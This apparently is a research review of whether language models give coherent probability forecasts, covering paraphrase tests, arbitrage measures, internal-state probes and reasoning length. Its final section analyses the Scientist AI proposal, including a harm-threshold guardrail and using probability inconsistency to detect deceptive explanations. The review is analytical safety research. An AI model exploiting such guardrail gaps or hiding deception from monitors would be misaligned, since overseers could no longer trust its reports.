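In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 showed the human pattern. They used 24 pairs of events set in 2025, such as generative AI being a trillion-dollar market and AI-designed antibiotics being available on prescription. They asked the models for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other, then combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero if the probabilities are coherent.

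As with people, sums with as many added as subtracted terms came out close to zero, and those with extra added terms came out too high. Larger models made smaller errors. When the researchers repeated each question five times, answers near 0.5 varied most, as people's do.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word leads it to do something like the Bayesian sampler's calculation. But as they point out, a forecaster who answered 0.50 to everything would make the same kind of errors in the sums. A model that gave informed answers to some questions and 0.50 to the rest would also appear to be pulled towards 0.5. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any working.

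More recent models err in different directions. If a pull towards 0.5 caused the conflicts in *Latent Coherence*, models with similar underlying beliefs should err in the same direction on the same questions. On linked claims with verbal evidence, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.32 lower in log-odds than its other answers implied, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's were 0.19 higher. The study suggests the failures come from each model's training rather than from a shared rule of thumb.

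### Whether a stated number expresses a belief

Matta and colleagues point out that incoherent answers mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that its answers don't report them faithfully, or both. To separate these explanations, they test whether a measure of confidence stays the same when the question or answer is reworded. If it does and the answers still conflict, they attribute the conflict to the beliefs.

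None of Matta and colleagues' three measures clearly passed the test of staying stable when a question is reworded. Stated confidence changed by only 0.025 between paraphrases, but mainly because it was almost always near 1, and it could differ greatly between two answers with the same meaning. The share of repeated runs that gave a particular answer changed by 0.163. They still describe the conflicts in these shares as failures of the model itself, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. Even passing the test would not prove that claim, because conflicts caused by rounding can also persist when a question is reworded.

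The question can also affect the answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about a person named Kang Ji-hwan. It might give a 60 percent probability that he was born in 1980 and, in another session, a 60 percent probability that he was born in 1990. This may not be strictly irrational, because the model has different information in each session, namely that someone thought that particular year worth asking about.

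They tested the idea by asking Qwen3-8B for its confidence in ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total confidence was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, where it presumably knew less. The answer it was most likely to write matched the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 questions. Dividing each confidence by the total, and combining the result with the share of repeated answers, improved calibration. But the method assumes that the model's underlying beliefs are coherent, so its success is only indirect evidence that they are.

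Forecasts about AI could have the same problem. If a question mentions a binding limit on training runs, the model might assign that limit a higher probability than it would if it were listing possible policies itself.

#### One belief behind many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could explain a model's answers to many questions about one uncertain fact. The fact was whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. There were 500 cases for each type of fact, and a model answered 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

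The researchers inferred the model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the inferred belief explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the other answers. Predictions were much worse for weaker models. Some weaker models gave answers that seemed to conflict but still depended on the same belief. Such a model might assign an event a 60 percent probability and then reject a bet that is favourable at that probability, because it does not convert its belief into decisions on the scale the prompt specifies.

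This is good evidence that capable models have stable beliefs about individual facts. It is weaker evidence that they have a single coherent view of the world, because Smolin and Wilder did not test whether beliefs about different events are consistent with each other. A model could act on P(B) = 0.20 across all 16 prompts and still give conditional forecasts that imply P(B) = 0.255.

Models' internal states may contain more coherent probabilities than their answers do. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) extracted probabilities for an event and its opposite from these states. The extracted probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones and close to the true values. The match with the true values is more informative than the coherence, which is partly built in because the extraction program is trained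 under the constraint that the two probabilities add up to 1. Dies and colleagues found nearly coherent probabilities in internal states too, but their separately trained classifiers may also have produced some of that coherence.

### Remarks that should not matter

*Dutch Books for Language Models* tested how GPT-OSS-120B's share-return forecasts changed when the prompt included a short note from the person asking. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Irrelevant details could raise the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

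A small influence is enough to make a model's answers incoherent. Suppose a model would normally give an event 0.40 and its opposite 0.60, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

However, the note about 70 percent is an imperfect test of reasoning. It refers to whichever event the session asks about, so one session contains an opinion that the event is likely and another contains an opinion that its opposite is likely. A forecaster who gave each opinion a little weight would be incoherent without reasoning badly in either session. This does not excuse incoherence caused by the coffee or by a note about a phone battery at 70 percent, because neither is evidence about share prices.

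Relevant information sometimes made the answers less coherent too. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. One possible reason is that the model weighs the headline anew in each session. The same could happen with forecasts about AI policy, where almost all the evidence is of this kind.

The sampling account fits this model poorly, because 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five repeats. Under that account, answers vary so little only in two cases. Either the forecaster uses a great many simulations, which nearly removes the pull towards 0.5, or the pull is strong enough to keep every answer close to 0.5.

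### Asking all 14 questions together

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would cause. *Dutch Books for Language Models* suggests that models may be able to forecast more coherently when they have to reason across events.

The result shows that the model can apply the rules of probability to these events, but not that its separate answers came from a single picture of the world. A model that sees the whole list can choose a probability for each of the four ranges, such as 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16, and add them up to answer everything else. Its answers would be just as coherent if it had chosen those four numbers arbitrarily.

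Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, but asking about two events with no such simple relation increased it. Seeing more questions was therefore not enough, and the improvement probably depends on the model detecting a simple sum and adjusting its answers to satisfy it. People may differ from the model in this. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, found that people's confidence judgements were generally more coherent than chance whether they saw a list of separate statements or the same statements arranged as explicit inferences.

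Researchers could test this better by asking all 66 questions of the six-event test in one conversation, then repeating them in a different order in new conversations. If the model has a stable picture of the events, P(B|A) should be about the same each time. If it is 0.50 in one conversation and 0.30 in another, and each set of answers is coherent, the model is constructing a new picture each time and doing the arithmetic correctly.

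### Whether more reasoning helps

If the conflicts came from hasty calculation, longer reasoning should reduce them. *Latent Coherence* found no sign that it did. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Gemini, GLM and Grok used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. DeepSeek used 16,900 and ranked third for coherence.

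These models differ in many other ways, so the study also compared answers from the same model. Harder questions can lead to both longer reasoning and larger conflicts, which would hide any benefit of longer reasoning. To avoid this, the study checked whether, among the three wordings of each question, the one that led to longer reasoning had a smaller residual. The correlations were between −0.08 and +0.13, and none differed clearly from zero. The study did not vary the reasoning setting, so it compared only differences in length that arose on their own, and doubling the amount of reasoning might still help.

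*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on an invented science of proteins, in which they had to update the probabilities of several protein classes after each experiment. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even in problems with no exact formula. These models can reason correctly from a single distribution when the problem supplies one, but for questions about AI in 2032 they have to form the distribution themselves.

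A researcher who finds no mistake in the written reasoning for two conflicting forecasts could still miss the cause of the conflict, because the reasoning may not reveal it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), when a forecasting model had to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67 percent of the questions, and its stated confidence hardly depended on the reasoning. In 119 cases, its forecast shifted but its reasoning did not mention what had influenced the forecast.

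### Which errors point to which cause

Researchers can learn more from the pattern of conflicts than from their existence.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Noise | Conflicts change direction between repeats and shrink when answers are averaged |
| Misreading | The wrong answer matches the right answer to a different question, and clearer wording removes the conflict |
| Bad arithmetic | Conflicts remain when the prompt supplies every number, grow with the number of steps, and disappear when the model can run code |
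| Missing knowledge | Rival claims all get high probabilities, and supplying the facts reduces the conflict |
| No stable picture | Conflicts persist across wordings although the facts are supplied and the arithmetic is correct |

In the running example, a researcher could give the model its own answers for P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not A) and ask what they imply for P(B). A correct reply of 0.255 would rule out an arithmetic error in that step. The researcher could then repeat the original questions in several wordings, with and without a summary of the relevant facts.

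The existing results suggest that incoherence has several causes. The two wrong answers about batteries in *Latent Coherence* were misreadings. Bad arithmetic is an unlikely cause in the simplest problems, because all seven models were almost exactly coherent on them when the prompt gave every number. It may contribute in longer problems, such as the linked claims with numerical evidence.

Changes other than the notes also affected coherence in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range made its answers more coherent, which suggests it had sometimes miscounted or estimated the numbers. Instructing it to count the returns in each range itself and then apply its judgement made its answers much less coherent.

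Verbal evidence mainly affects the numbers that models put into their calculations. Averaged over the seven models in *Latent Coherence*, the probabilities of the hidden causes were off by 0.13 in log-odds with numerical evidence and 0.69 with verbal evidence. The conditional probabilities were off by 0.07 and 0.63. Such errors cause conflicts only if the numbers change between sessions or the model combines them wrongly. When the evidence was verbal, Gemini's conflicts persisted across wordings, so it is the model most likely to have lacked a stable representation of these problems.

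### Scientist AI

The cause of incoherence matters for Scientist AI, LawZero's proposal for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its predictor can answer a question directly or average over possible explanations. When it averages, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that may be relevant, and the predictor estimates how likely they are and what would follow if they were true. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct estimates to be "potentially incoherent" and use the averages partly to correct this.

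Conflicts between the two methods could affect safety decisions. A guardrail would block an output if its predicted log-odds of causing harm exceeded those of giving no answer by more than a set threshold. Suppose giving no answer has a 0.001 chance of leading to harm and the threshold is 1.0. The guardrail would allow the output if it used a direct estimate of 0.002, which is 0.69 higher in log-odds, but block it if it used an average of 0.003, which is 1.10 higher.

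Averaging more samples would help if the difference is noise, but not if it is persistent. Misreadings could be especially harmful because the predictor has to distinguish what an action would cause from what learning that it was taken would imply.

The results for current models do not show that Scientist AI would fail in this way, because its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities and it would not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues accept that exact calculation is intractable and that the predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution, so they propose leaving a safety margin and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. Their safety argument concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Scattered inconsistencies would not have this effect, and the argument does not cover harm from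 honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that an explanation that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion must contain inconsistent probabilities, so their proposed training would penalise it. This could discourage deceptive explanations. But noise, misreadings and changing interpretations can produce the same inconsistencies, so using inconsistency to detect deception in a current model would produce many false alarms.
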